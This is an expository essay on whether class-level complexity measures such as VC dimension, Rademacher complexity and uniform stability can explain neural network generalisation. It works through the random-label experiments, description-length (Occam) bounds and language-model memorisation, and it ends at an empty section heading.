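# Can a complexity measure of a whole architecture explain why neural networks generalise?

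## Generalisation gaps, uniform convergence and measures of capacity

Generalisation is the ability of a rule learned from examples to give correct answers on new examples of the same kind. A neural network expresses such a rule as a chain of simple operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The layout of the chain is the network's architecture, and training is the search for weights that make the rule agree with the examples. Statistical learning theory studies when that agreement carries over to new examples. Its classical answer, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, is that a rule generalises if it comes from a limited enough collection of rules. This answer is hard to reconcile with modern networks. They often have far more weights than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, which would lead us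 to expect poor results on new ones, but they still do well. It is therefore unclear whether any measure of the whole collection of rules can explain their success.

### Training error and true error

When the task is to sort photographs into classes, for example, the theory assumes a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$ of a photograph and its correct label. The learner doesn't know $D$ and has only a sample $S$ of $n$ pairs drawn independently from it. A loss function scores each prediction, and the simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The training error $L_S(f)$ of a function $f$ is its average loss on the sample, and its true error $L_D(f)$ is its expected loss on a fresh draw from $D$. The generalisation gap is $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$, and a complexity measure is a number meant to bound or predict this gap.

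Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 weights, on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10. This is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Without the usual aids against overfitting, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on 10,000 others, a gap of about 14 percentage points.

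If somebody fixes $f$ before seeing any data, the gap is no mystery. The training error is then an average of $n$ independent scores, and the law of large numbers pulls it towards the true error. Hoeffding's inequality makes this quantitative:

$$\Pr\big[L_D(f) - L_S(f) > s\big] \le e^{-2ns^2}.$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) derives a limit on the probability that a fixed function's true error $L_D$ exceeds its training error $L_S$ on $n$ examples by more than $s$. The expected value of $e^{tn(L_D - L_S)}$ is at most $e^{nt^2/8}$ for any positive $t$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its mean, then shows that the probability is at most $e^{nt^2/8 - nts}$. This bound is smallest at $t = 4s$, where it equals $e^{-2ns^2}$. With 50,000 examples, the true error exceeds the training error by more than 0.7 percentage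 points on fewer than one sample in a hundred.

A bound for a function fixed in advance does not apply directly to the trained network, because training uses the sample to select a function that does well on it. Suppose a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times. Each person has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten heads, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore doesn't apply to a person selected because they got ten heads.

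The failure can be total, as with a procedure that stores the training photographs in a table, repeats the stored label for any photograph in the table, and answers "aeroplane" for everything else. Its training error is zero on every sample, but its true error on ten equally common classes is about 90%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each fixed table, since very few samples make that particular table look good. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes this in terms of "bad" datasets. Each function has its own small set of samples on which training error is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that set but doesn't determine which samples belong to it, so every sample could be a bad one for the function that training extracts from it.

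### The price of choosing among many functions

The standard solution is uniform convergence, a guarantee that, with high probability over the sample, training error and true error are close for every function in a set at once. The guarantee covers the learned function, however training found it, because that function is in the set. Here the set is the function class $\mathcal F$, which contains all the input-output functions that the architecture can represent with some setting of its weights.

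Suppose first that $\mathcal F$ contains a finite number $M$ of functions. Each has its own set of bad samples, those on which the gap exceeds $s$, and each such set has probability at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. The probability that a sample is bad for at least one function is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities. This step is the union bound, and it gives $Me^{-2ns^2}$. Set that equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

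$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Alquier attributes the logarithm of $M$ to the need to learn which of $M$ predictors is best. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term rises only from 0.7 percentage points for a single function to 1.6 for a billion.

A computer commonly stores a weight in 32 bits, so the class of networks with a given architecture is finite. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) applies the finite-class argument to networks with discrete weights in this way. The small Inception network has at most $2^{32 \times 1{,}649{,}402}$ settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. Dividing by twice the number of training examples, 50,000, gives 366. The square root of 366 gives a bound of about 19 on the generalisation gap, which can't exceed 1.

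Even with weights coarsened to a single bit each, the bound is still 3.4. $M$ should also count functions rather than settings, but correcting this would not help much. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) notes that several bit strings can encode the same predictor. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, for example, leaves the predictor unchanged. But a layer of 512 interchangeable units has 512! orderings, and the logarithm of that number is about 2,700, which is negligible compared with 36.6 million.

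The bound can be sharper for functions that interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly. A function with true error $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ independent examples without a mistake with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The same union bound then limits the true error to $(\ln M + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, with no square root. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents this as an Occam principle, which says that a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. For the Inception network, this version gives 732, which is worse than the 19 from the first bound, because dropping a square root only helps when the number under it is below 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take about 366 million training images with this version and 1.8 billion with the first.

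With 50,000 examples, the first bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if $\ln M$ is no more than about 1,000. About 1,440 bits are then enough to specify any one of the $M$ functions, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per weight. Any bound of this type that works for such a network must use a far shorter way to specify the function that training returns. Bounds that depend on each function's own description length start from this idea.

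### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

With real-valued weights, $M$ is infinite, so the finite-class bound gives no guarantee. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of functions with the number of different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of points. A class of two-valued classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

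For example, a threshold rule on a line answers $+1$ to the right of some cut-off and $-1$ to the left. Such rules can give a single point either label, but given two points, they can't label the left one $+1$ and the right one $-1$. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. On $n$ points it produces only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ conceivable labellings. The number of labellings also grows slowly for any other class of finite VC dimension $k$. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it is at most $(en/k)^k$ once $n$ exceeds $k$.

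To turn the count into a bound, the proof in Zhao brings in a second, imaginary sample of the same size and uses the error on it as a stand-in for the true error. Only the labellings of $2n$ points matter after that, and the union bound runs over those. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in the class and for $n \ge k$,

$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\big(k\ln(en/k) + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}},$$

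where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the distribution. The VC dimension does roughly the job that $\ln M$ did before. It is also more than a convenience of the proof. A class of two-valued functions is learnable under every possible distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a theorem of Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth that Zhao treats as central.

VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of weights. The one-parameter family $\mathrm{sign}(\sin(ax))$ has infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably placed points. For networks of units that output only a sign, Zhao derives an upper limit of order $p \log p$ for $p$ weights. A bound based on this limit is informative only when the examples outnumber the weights, but the Inception network has 33 weights per image.

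Since VC dimension looks for the worst possible placement of points, one might hope for something better from the inputs that actually occurred. Empirical Rademacher complexity is computed on those inputs. Toss a fair coin for each training input $x_i$ to get a random sign $\sigma_i$, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over all coin tosses:

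$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

For functions with values $\pm 1$, the result lies between 0 and 1. A class with one function scores 0, because its agreement with the coin flips averages 0, and a class that can produce every labelling scores 1. On two points, threshold rules can match three of the four sign patterns perfectly, and their best agreement with the fourth is 0, so they score 3/4. They score 2/3 on three points, and the score keeps falling towards 0 as the number of points grows.

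The corresponding bound for $\pm 1$ classifiers holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$:

$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The general theorem concerns the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which depend on the true labels $y_i$. But the labels enter only through the products $\sigma_i y_i$. Since $\sigma_i$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, multiplying it by a fixed label of $\pm 1$ doesn't change its distribution, so the labels drop out. Empirical Rademacher complexity therefore depends on the class and the unlabelled inputs, and is the same whether the labels are sensible or nonsense. VC dimension doesn't even depend on the inputs. Both are class-level measures, meaning that their values are determined by the function class, the sample size and at most the unlabelled inputs.

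Zhang and colleagues found that large image networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. They concluded that the Rademacher complexity of these networks is about 1, the maximum, which makes the generalisation bound trivial.

### Certifying an error and explaining it

The bound of 19 for the Inception network is valid, since the true gap is below 19 and the bound's assumptions hold if the examples are independent draws and the architecture was chosen in advance. But it is also vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than random guessing would achieve. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. With ten equally common classes, random guessing has an error of 90%, so a bound on the error must be below 90% to avoid being vacuous.

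Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, compute non-vacuous bounds for trained image networks with up to 600 million weights. These bounds are still not tight, meaning close to the true error. How close a bound must be to count as tight is a matter of convention. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) proposes that it should have the same order of magnitude as the best test-set estimates for the dataset. This standard is lenient, since a bound of 9% on an error of 2% would meet it.

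A held-out test set gives a tighter bound on the true error than almost any other method, so the problem would have been solved long ago if tightness were all that mattered. The test images played no part in training, so the network is a fixed function with respect to them, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, without a union bound over the networks that training could have chosen. The Inception network misclassified 14.25% of 10,000 test images, so its true error is below 15.8% with 99% confidence, provided nobody used those images to choose the network.

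The test-set bound cannot explain why a network generalises. Nagarajan observes that it explains good performance on unseen data by good performance on held-out data, when the puzzle was how training could find a function that suits images it never used. The same test would certify the lookup table's error of about 90% just as accurately. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, call the test-set bound "essentially silent" as a theory, because the estimate depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. It doesn't predict what would happen with a wider network or a larger sample. Gonon (2026), in *same model, same optimizer -- different generalization*, accordingly says that test sets certify the error, while generalisation bounds are meant to identify the property of the learning set-up that keeps it low.

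There is less agreement about what information an explanation may use. Nagarajan starts from the rule that the explainer should have no more information than the learner had, which excludes held-out data, though he questions this rule later in his thesis. He also accepts a numerically large bound if it tracks the true gap, shrinking with more data and growing with noisier labels. This test seems reasonable, but it is still demanding, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that many published bounds fail it.

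A complexity measure of a whole class of classifiers can explain generalisation in some cases. A linear classifier on $p$ input features has VC dimension about $p$. If it separates a training sample much larger than $p$, Dziugaite and colleagues note, the VC bound alone is enough to explain why it does well on new data, and the details of the training algorithm are irrelevant. If $p$ then grows while the sample size and the performance on new data stay the same, the VC bound gets steadily worse, and the performance needs another explanation.

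## The argument from one architecture trained on true and on random labels

The growing linear classifier is a problem for VC dimension, but it doesn't rule out a better measure of the function class that stays small as $p$ grows. The main experiment of Zhang and colleagues makes such a measure unlikely. They trained the same architectures on the same images twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The Inception network had a gap of 14 percentage points with the correct labels and 90 with the random ones, although any class-level measure has the same value in both cases.

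### Training on random labels

In the random-label test, every training image gets a new label before training, drawn uniformly at random from the available classes, and keeps it throughout. A picture of a dog may be labelled an aeroplane. The architecture and the training settings don't change. The training algorithm was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Training still succeeded, without slowing down much, even though the new labels have nothing to do with the images.

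On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested the small Inception network, a small version of AlexNet (an older image network) and two plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the full-sized Inception V3. The table shows the runs without explicit regularisation (the usual methods for reducing overfitting). Each gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. With true labels, training accuracy was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.53% on ImageNet.

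| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% | 0.49 | 0.89 |
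| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The networks took longer to fit the random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The ImageNet network missed about one label in twenty, but nobody had tuned its settings for random labels, and Zhang and colleagues think some tuning would probably have closed the gap. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, conclude that we may learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance.

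Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, giving each label a probability $p$ of being replaced by a random class. On CIFAR-10 the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error climbed steadily towards 90%. At intermediate levels, the networks therefore learned something useful from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

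The networks did not need real photographs to fit the training set. They still fitted it when Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels, first with one permutation for all images and then with a different one for each, and finally replaced the images with Gaussian noise. With noise images, the loss started to fall sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

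The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also warns that proving that training converges may give no insight into generalisation, because training drives the loss to zero whether or not the labels make sense.

### The argument as a proposition

Suppose there are $k$ classes. Let $D$ be the true distribution of labelled images, and let $D'$ have the same images but labels drawn uniformly at random. Write $A(S)$ for the function that training returns on a sample $S$ of $n$ examples. Let $B$ be a number that may depend on the architecture, the training algorithm, $n$ and the unlabelled images, but not on the labels. Assume two things:

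1. $B$ is a valid bound for every distribution. Whatever distribution $Q$ the examples come from, $L_Q(A(S)) - L_S(A(S)) \le B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. Training fits random labels. When $S$ comes from $D'$, the training error $L_S(A(S))$ is at most $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\eta$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta-\eta$ over a sample from the *true* distribution $D$,

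$$B \ge 1 - \frac1k - \tau.$$

The proof starts with a sample from $D'$. A fresh label from $D'$ is independent of its image, so every function is right with probability exactly $1/k$ and has true error $1-1/k$. By the second assumption, the training error is at most $\tau$, so the gap is at least $1-1/k-\tau$. By the first assumption, $B$ is at least as large as the gap. These two bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta-\eta$, and then $B$ is at least $1-1/k-\tau$. Since $B$ doesn't depend on the labels, and the images have the same distribution under $D$ and $D'$, $B$ is just as likely to be this large when the labels are correct.

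Any uniform convergence bound that holds for every distribution satisfies the first assumption, since a guarantee for all functions in the class includes the one that training returns. On CIFAR-10, with $k=10$ and $\tau=0$, the bound must be at least 0.90 for both true and random labels. With true labels, it therefore cannot guarantee an error below 90%, which is what guessing achieves. On ImageNet, $B$ must be at least $0.999-0.048=0.951$, and adding the training error on true labels gives a guarantee of about 95.6% at best. Guessing has an error of 99.9%, so the proposition doesn't quite force the bound to be vacuous, but the guarantee is still too far above the measured error of 40% to be useful.

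The proposition lets $B$ depend on the training algorithm because training might reach only a few of the huge number of functions the architecture can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a restatement of the 2016 paper, call the size of this reachable set the effective capacity. If it were small, the classical theory could still work, but the random labels should then have produced a high training error, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They didn't, so the reachable set, taken over all labellings, is large too.

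### A loose bound and a wrong estimate

Some complexity measures serve to predict the gap rather than to bound it. Call the prediction $v$. For the Inception network, the gap is 0.1425 with true labels and 0.9022 with random ones, and a class-level measure gives the same $v$ for both. By the triangle inequality,

$$|v-0.1425| + |v-0.9022| \ge 0.7597,$$

so at least one of the two errors is about 0.38 or more. The best choice is the midpoint, 0.52, which is wrong by 0.38 in both cases. For ImageNet the unavoidable error is about 0.28.

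A class-level estimate therefore can't be accurate on both datasets, because no number is close to both 0.14 and 0.90. An upper bound of 0.90 is valid for both, though far too high for the true labels. The 2021 restatement doesn't quite distinguish estimates from bounds. It proposes the random-label test as a criterion for "any purported measure of generalization", and concludes that a measure with the same value on both datasets can't be a good one. That conclusion follows for an estimate, but the test shows only that such a bound must be loose when the labels are true.

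The experiment therefore does not refute any theorem of the classical theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theory's guarantees cover the worst possible distribution, and that a class without such a guarantee may still do well on particular distributions. But a guarantee that the gap is below 0.90 does not explain why it is 0.14. It also cannot explain the differences between architectures, since a valid class-level bound is about 0.9 or more for all four CIFAR-10 networks in the table, while their gaps with true labels range from 0.14 to 0.49.

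### The same argument on a line

Gonon reduces the experiment to points between $-1$ and $1$, where the correct label is the sign of $x$. He replaces a fraction $p$ of the labels with random signs, which flips about half of the replaced labels. He then trains a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on 32 such points until it fits them all. Each unit can add one bend to the function, so the network has more than enough bends to fit 32 points. A linear rule couldn't fit the random labels, because it changes sign at most once and they alternate many times.

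On fresh points, every function gets half of the randomised labels wrong, so no function has a true error below $p/2$. Since the training error is zero, the gap is at least $p/2$, and Gonon takes it to be about $p/2$. It could be larger at intermediate $p$, because a function that fits a flipped label may also get the neighbouring points wrong, but the argument uses only $p=0$ and $p=1$. At $p=1$ every function has a true error of exactly $1/2$, so a valid bound on the gap that does not depend on the labels must be at least $1/2$. The bound is therefore also at least $1/2$ at $p=0$, where the network only has to change sign once and the gap is close to zero.

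Sterkenburg and colleagues give a general version of the argument. If label noise gives even the best possible function an error of $q$, any function that fits the training set exactly has a gap of at least $q$, however large the training set. They conclude that bounds for such functions are vacuous, which seems too strong when $q$ is small, since a bound of 0.05 would be quite informative if $q$ were 0.05. But the inequality rules out any bound that shrinks to zero with more data, and a class-level bound has to allow for the largest possible $q$, which is $1-1/k$.

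### Functions that fit the training set and fail elsewhere

Uniform convergence over the whole class gives no useful guarantee even on realistic data, because the class contains functions that fit correctly labelled training examples but predict badly on new ones. So a defender of class-level bounds can't save this approach by giving up the proposition's first assumption, even though nobody needs a guarantee for random labels.

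Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $n$ correctly labelled images, every function in $\mathcal F$ has a training error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. Draw two such samples, $S$ and $T$, independently. With probability at least $1-2\delta$ the guarantee holds for both, and then $L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$. But if the architecture can produce any labelling of the $2n$ images, $\mathcal F$ contains a function that is right on all of $S$ and wrong on all of $T$. Its two errors differ by 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $1/2$. (This needs $\delta$ below $1/2$ and no image that appears in both samples.)

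The partial-corruption experiments come close to producing this function. If half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are random, a network that fits them all correctly classifies the roughly 25,000 untouched images but agrees with the true label on about a tenth of the other 25,000. Both halves are ordinary samples from the true distribution once we restore the correct labels, so the same reasoning gives $\varepsilon \ge 0.45$ for $n = 25{,}000$.

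Training on correct labels doesn't return such a function. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) adopts the working hypothesis that training algorithms have a bias which "breaks the equivalence among all the models that interpolate the observed data". Uniform convergence over the whole class does not use that bias. One could instead require uniform convergence only for the functions that training selects, but this can also fail, for different reasons.

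One kind of class-level claim is consistent with both arguments: a bound on the generalisation gap of only the trained network, under an assumption about the data that excludes random labels. That assumption would then be part of the explanation, so the architecture could not explain the small gap by itself.

### VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability

Rademacher complexity is the measure closest to the experiment, since it averages how well the class can match random signs on the training inputs. A single random labelling gives a good estimate of this average because flipping one sign changes the best achievable agreement by at most $2/n$. With 50,000 images, the agreement for one random draw is almost certainly within 0.02 of the average. Training might miss the best function in the class, but that would only make the true value higher. The experiments used ten classes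 rather than two, but Zhang and colleagues consider the step to related two-class problems straightforward, and so arrive at a complexity of about 1.

For VC dimension, the evidence from training is less direct. Shattering $n$ points requires every labelling, and no experiment can run through all $2^{50{,}000}$ of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a theorem: a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can produce any labels on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The network computes

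$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\, 0\}.$$

We choose a direction $a$ along which no two points have the same position, and number the points in order of their positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$. We then place the thresholds so that $b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < \dots < b_n < t_n$. Only the first hidden unit is active at the first point, so $w_1$ alone determines the output there. The second point activates the first two units, and with $w_1$ fixed, we can choose $w_2$ to get the second output right. Continuing in this way fits all $n$ points. In matrix terms, the activations form a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and such a matrix is always invertible.

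The CIFAR-10 networks received images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so $d=2{,}352$ and the construction needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. It needs 50,000 hidden units in a single layer, but a version with depth $k$ needs a width only of order $n/k$. The theorem shows that a network can fit any labels with surprisingly few weights. The evidence that the Inception network can do so, and that training finds the right weights, comes only from the experiments.

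Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than of the function class. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if replacing one training example never changes the loss of the learned function on any example by more than $\beta$. The expected gap is then at most $\beta$. But this condition must hold for all training sets, including those with nonsensical labels. If an algorithm fits every labelling, changing the label of one training photograph from "cat" to "dog" and retraining changes the network's prediction for that photograph from "cat" to "dog". The loss on the pair (photograph, "cat") then rises from 0 to 1, so $\beta=1$, and the bound is useless because the gap can never exceed 1 anyway.

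Zhang and colleagues object that uniform stability ignores the labels, so its constant $\beta$ is the same whether the labels are correct or random. A result of Hardt, Recht and Singer bounds $\beta$ for stochastic gradient descent in terms of the number of training steps, but for networks it permits only a few passes over the data, and fitting random labels takes many. Weaker notions of stability take the data into account, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

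### When the premise holds

The proposition is not specific to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel method, which predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to the training images. It finds the weights by solving a system of $n$ linear equations, which has a solution for any labels. With true labels and no regularisation, its test error was 1.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With random labels the error would have to be 90%, so a class-level estimate would be off by at least 0.44 on one of the two, which is worse than for the Inception network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also argues that the effect is not peculiar to deep learning, using a Gaussian process, a related method, that fits CIFAR-10 exactly even as more of the labels are made wrong.

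The proposition requires training to fit the random labels, which doesn't always happen. AlexNet with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. The proposition then gives no useful lower limit for a bound that takes the penalty into account. But regularisation doesn't always prevent a network from fitting random labels. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. A later replication, in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), used a plain network, an image network called VGG and an LSTM, which processes sequences. The LSTM did not fit its random labels perfectly.

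Gil-Fuster, Eisert and Bravo-Prieto (2023) repeated the test with quantum neural networks, which are adjustable circuits that act on quantum states, in *Understanding quantum machine learning also requires rethinking generalization*. They trained the networks on 5 to 20 examples to sort states of matter into four phases. With random labels and up to 10 examples, the gap between training and test accuracy came close to 0.75, the maximum for four classes. With more examples, the networks could no longer fit all the random labels, and the gap shrank. These circuits were not overparameterised, so the argument doesn't require enormous models, only a training set small enough for the model to memorise.

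The argument does not apply to measures that depend on the labels, because they can take different values on the two datasets. In the 2026 replication, for example, the weights of the inner layers had low rank (few independent directions) after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. *Understanding Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning with Margins* (Hur and Park, 2024) found that, for quantum networks, a measure based on how clearly the network separates the classes predicted generalisation better than the number of parameters did.

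*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the random-label test to measure networks during ordinary training. Becker and colleagues trained an image network on the true ImageNet labels and, alongside it, a single extra layer to predict fixed random labels from the network's final features. By the end of training, the extra layer got about 70% of them right, although the random labels had no influence on the features. Becker and colleagues read this accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, but it describes the learned features rather than the function class, so it can change with the true labels. It is also doubtful that it explains generalisation, because penalising the network for making the random labels predictable raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100,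 a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

### Language models

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024), in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*, ran a version of the test on Llama 3, an already pretrained language model. They trained it further on questions whose answers were random 32-character strings. After about 100 passes, the loss was near zero, as it was with real answers, and the model's answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. They conclude that a language model can memorise random strings without generalising worse. But unrelated questions don't test generalisation from the random strings. The model could do no better than chance on new questions with their own random answers, so the gap between training and test performance on such questions is as large as it was for the image networks.

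In its main training, however, a language model sees far more text than it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens, the units of text that such models process. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random token from the vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 36,000 sequences.

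Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same storage rate holds at that size, which is far beyond the models they tested on random tokens, the model could store about 0.002 bits per token. Its training error on random text would stay high, so the second assumption of the proposition would fail.

A count of the weights can give a meaningful guarantee when a model has far fewer parameters than training tokens. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models with about one parameter for every 20 training tokens, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. The largest term in its bound grows with the number of bits in the weights per training token, which doesn't depend on the content of the text. In a typical case, the bound is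 about 1.8 units above the training loss of roughly 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is not vacuous, though it is far from tight.

The guarantee covers only the next token in contexts from the training text. For entirely new documents, each document counts as one example, and Finzi and colleagues note that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a bound that simply counts the weights is vacuous again. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtains document-level bounds that respond to the data. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence made these bounds worse, and the bound on the error of the model's top guess became vacuous.

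## Bounds that charge each function for its own description length

A class-level bound puts the same limit on the gap of every function, so the worst function in the class determines the limit for all of them. But a bound can hold for every function at once and still give each one a different limit. This takes only a small change to the union bound for finite classes, which allowed each of the $M$ functions the same probability $\delta/M$ of having a misleading sample, because $\delta$ can instead be divided unequally among the functions.

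### Unequal shares of the failure probability

Before seeing the labels, we give each function $f$ in a finite or countably infinite class a weight $P(f)$, such that the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are a prior. By Hoeffding's inequality, the gap of a fixed $f$ exceeds $s$ with probability at most $e^{-2ns^2}$. We set this equal to $\delta P(f)$ and solve for $s$, which gives $f$ its own limit. The probabilities $\delta P(f)$ add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

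$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With equal weights of $1/M$, this is the finite-class bound again. If $f$ fits every training example, the same sharing works with the sharper probability $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ and gives

$$L_D(f) \le \frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Any code for functions supplies suitable weights, provided no function's description is the beginning of another's. If $f$ has a description of $\ell(f)$ bits, the weights $2^{-\ell(f)}$ add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality, and can serve as the prior $P(f)$. The term $\ln(1/P(f))$ then becomes $\ell(f)\ln 2$. This gives the Occam bound, in which a function's guarantee gets worse with every bit of its description.

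The code must be fixed before anyone sees the labels. Otherwise, one could assign a one-bit description to whatever function training produced and claim a tight bound for it. But the code need not reflect how training works. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* stresses that a badly chosen prior loosens the bound without invalidating it.

Take 50,000 examples in ten classes, 99% confidence and no training errors. A lookup table has to store 50,000 labels at $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits each, or about 166,000 bits, and storing the photographs as well would only make it longer. Its bound is

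$$\frac{166{,}000 \times 0.693 + 4.6}{50{,}000} \approx 2.3,$$

which is vacuous. A rule that fits the same examples with a description of 5,000 bits gets a bound of 0.07, so its true error is at most 7%. (The square-root version gives 1.07 and 0.19.) A large enough network can represent both functions, so the class is the same in both cases, and so are its VC dimension and its Rademacher complexity.

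The Occam bound also passes the random-label test. Fewer than $2^L$ functions have descriptions shorter than $L$ bits, and each produces only one of the $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings of the 50,000 images. The chance that random labels match any function whose description is at least 20 bits shorter than the list of labels is therefore less than one in a million. With random labels, the zero-error bound is about 2.3 or more, whichever network the training returns, but it can be much smaller with true labels.

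For the Inception network, the square-root version of the bound is below the 90% error of random guessing only if the description is shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The weights take up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits each, so a code would have to shrink them by a factor of more than 450 to get below that length.

### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already used unequal shares for whole classes of functions. Take a nested sequence $\mathcal F_1 \subset \mathcal F_2 \subset \dots$, such as polynomial classifiers of increasing degree, with VC dimensions $k_1 \le k_2 \le \dots$, and give the $j$-th class a share $w_j$ of the failure probability. For every $j$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal F_j$ we then get

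$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\big(k_j\ln(en/k_j) + \ln(1/(w_j\delta))\big)}{n}}.$$

Structural risk minimisation is the learning rule that picks the function with the smallest bound. It moves to a richer class only if the training error falls by more than the penalty rises. If each class contains a single function, the bound needs no term for the size of a class, and the Occam bound can be used in the same way.

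Ordinary network training doesn't minimise such a sum, but the Occam bound still applies to its result. Structural risk minimisation also doesn't make the VC bound useful for a fixed architecture, because a class that contains the trained network may fit random labels just as well as the full class. The Occam bound can differ greatly between two functions in the same architecture because it treats each function as its own class.

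### Compressed image networks

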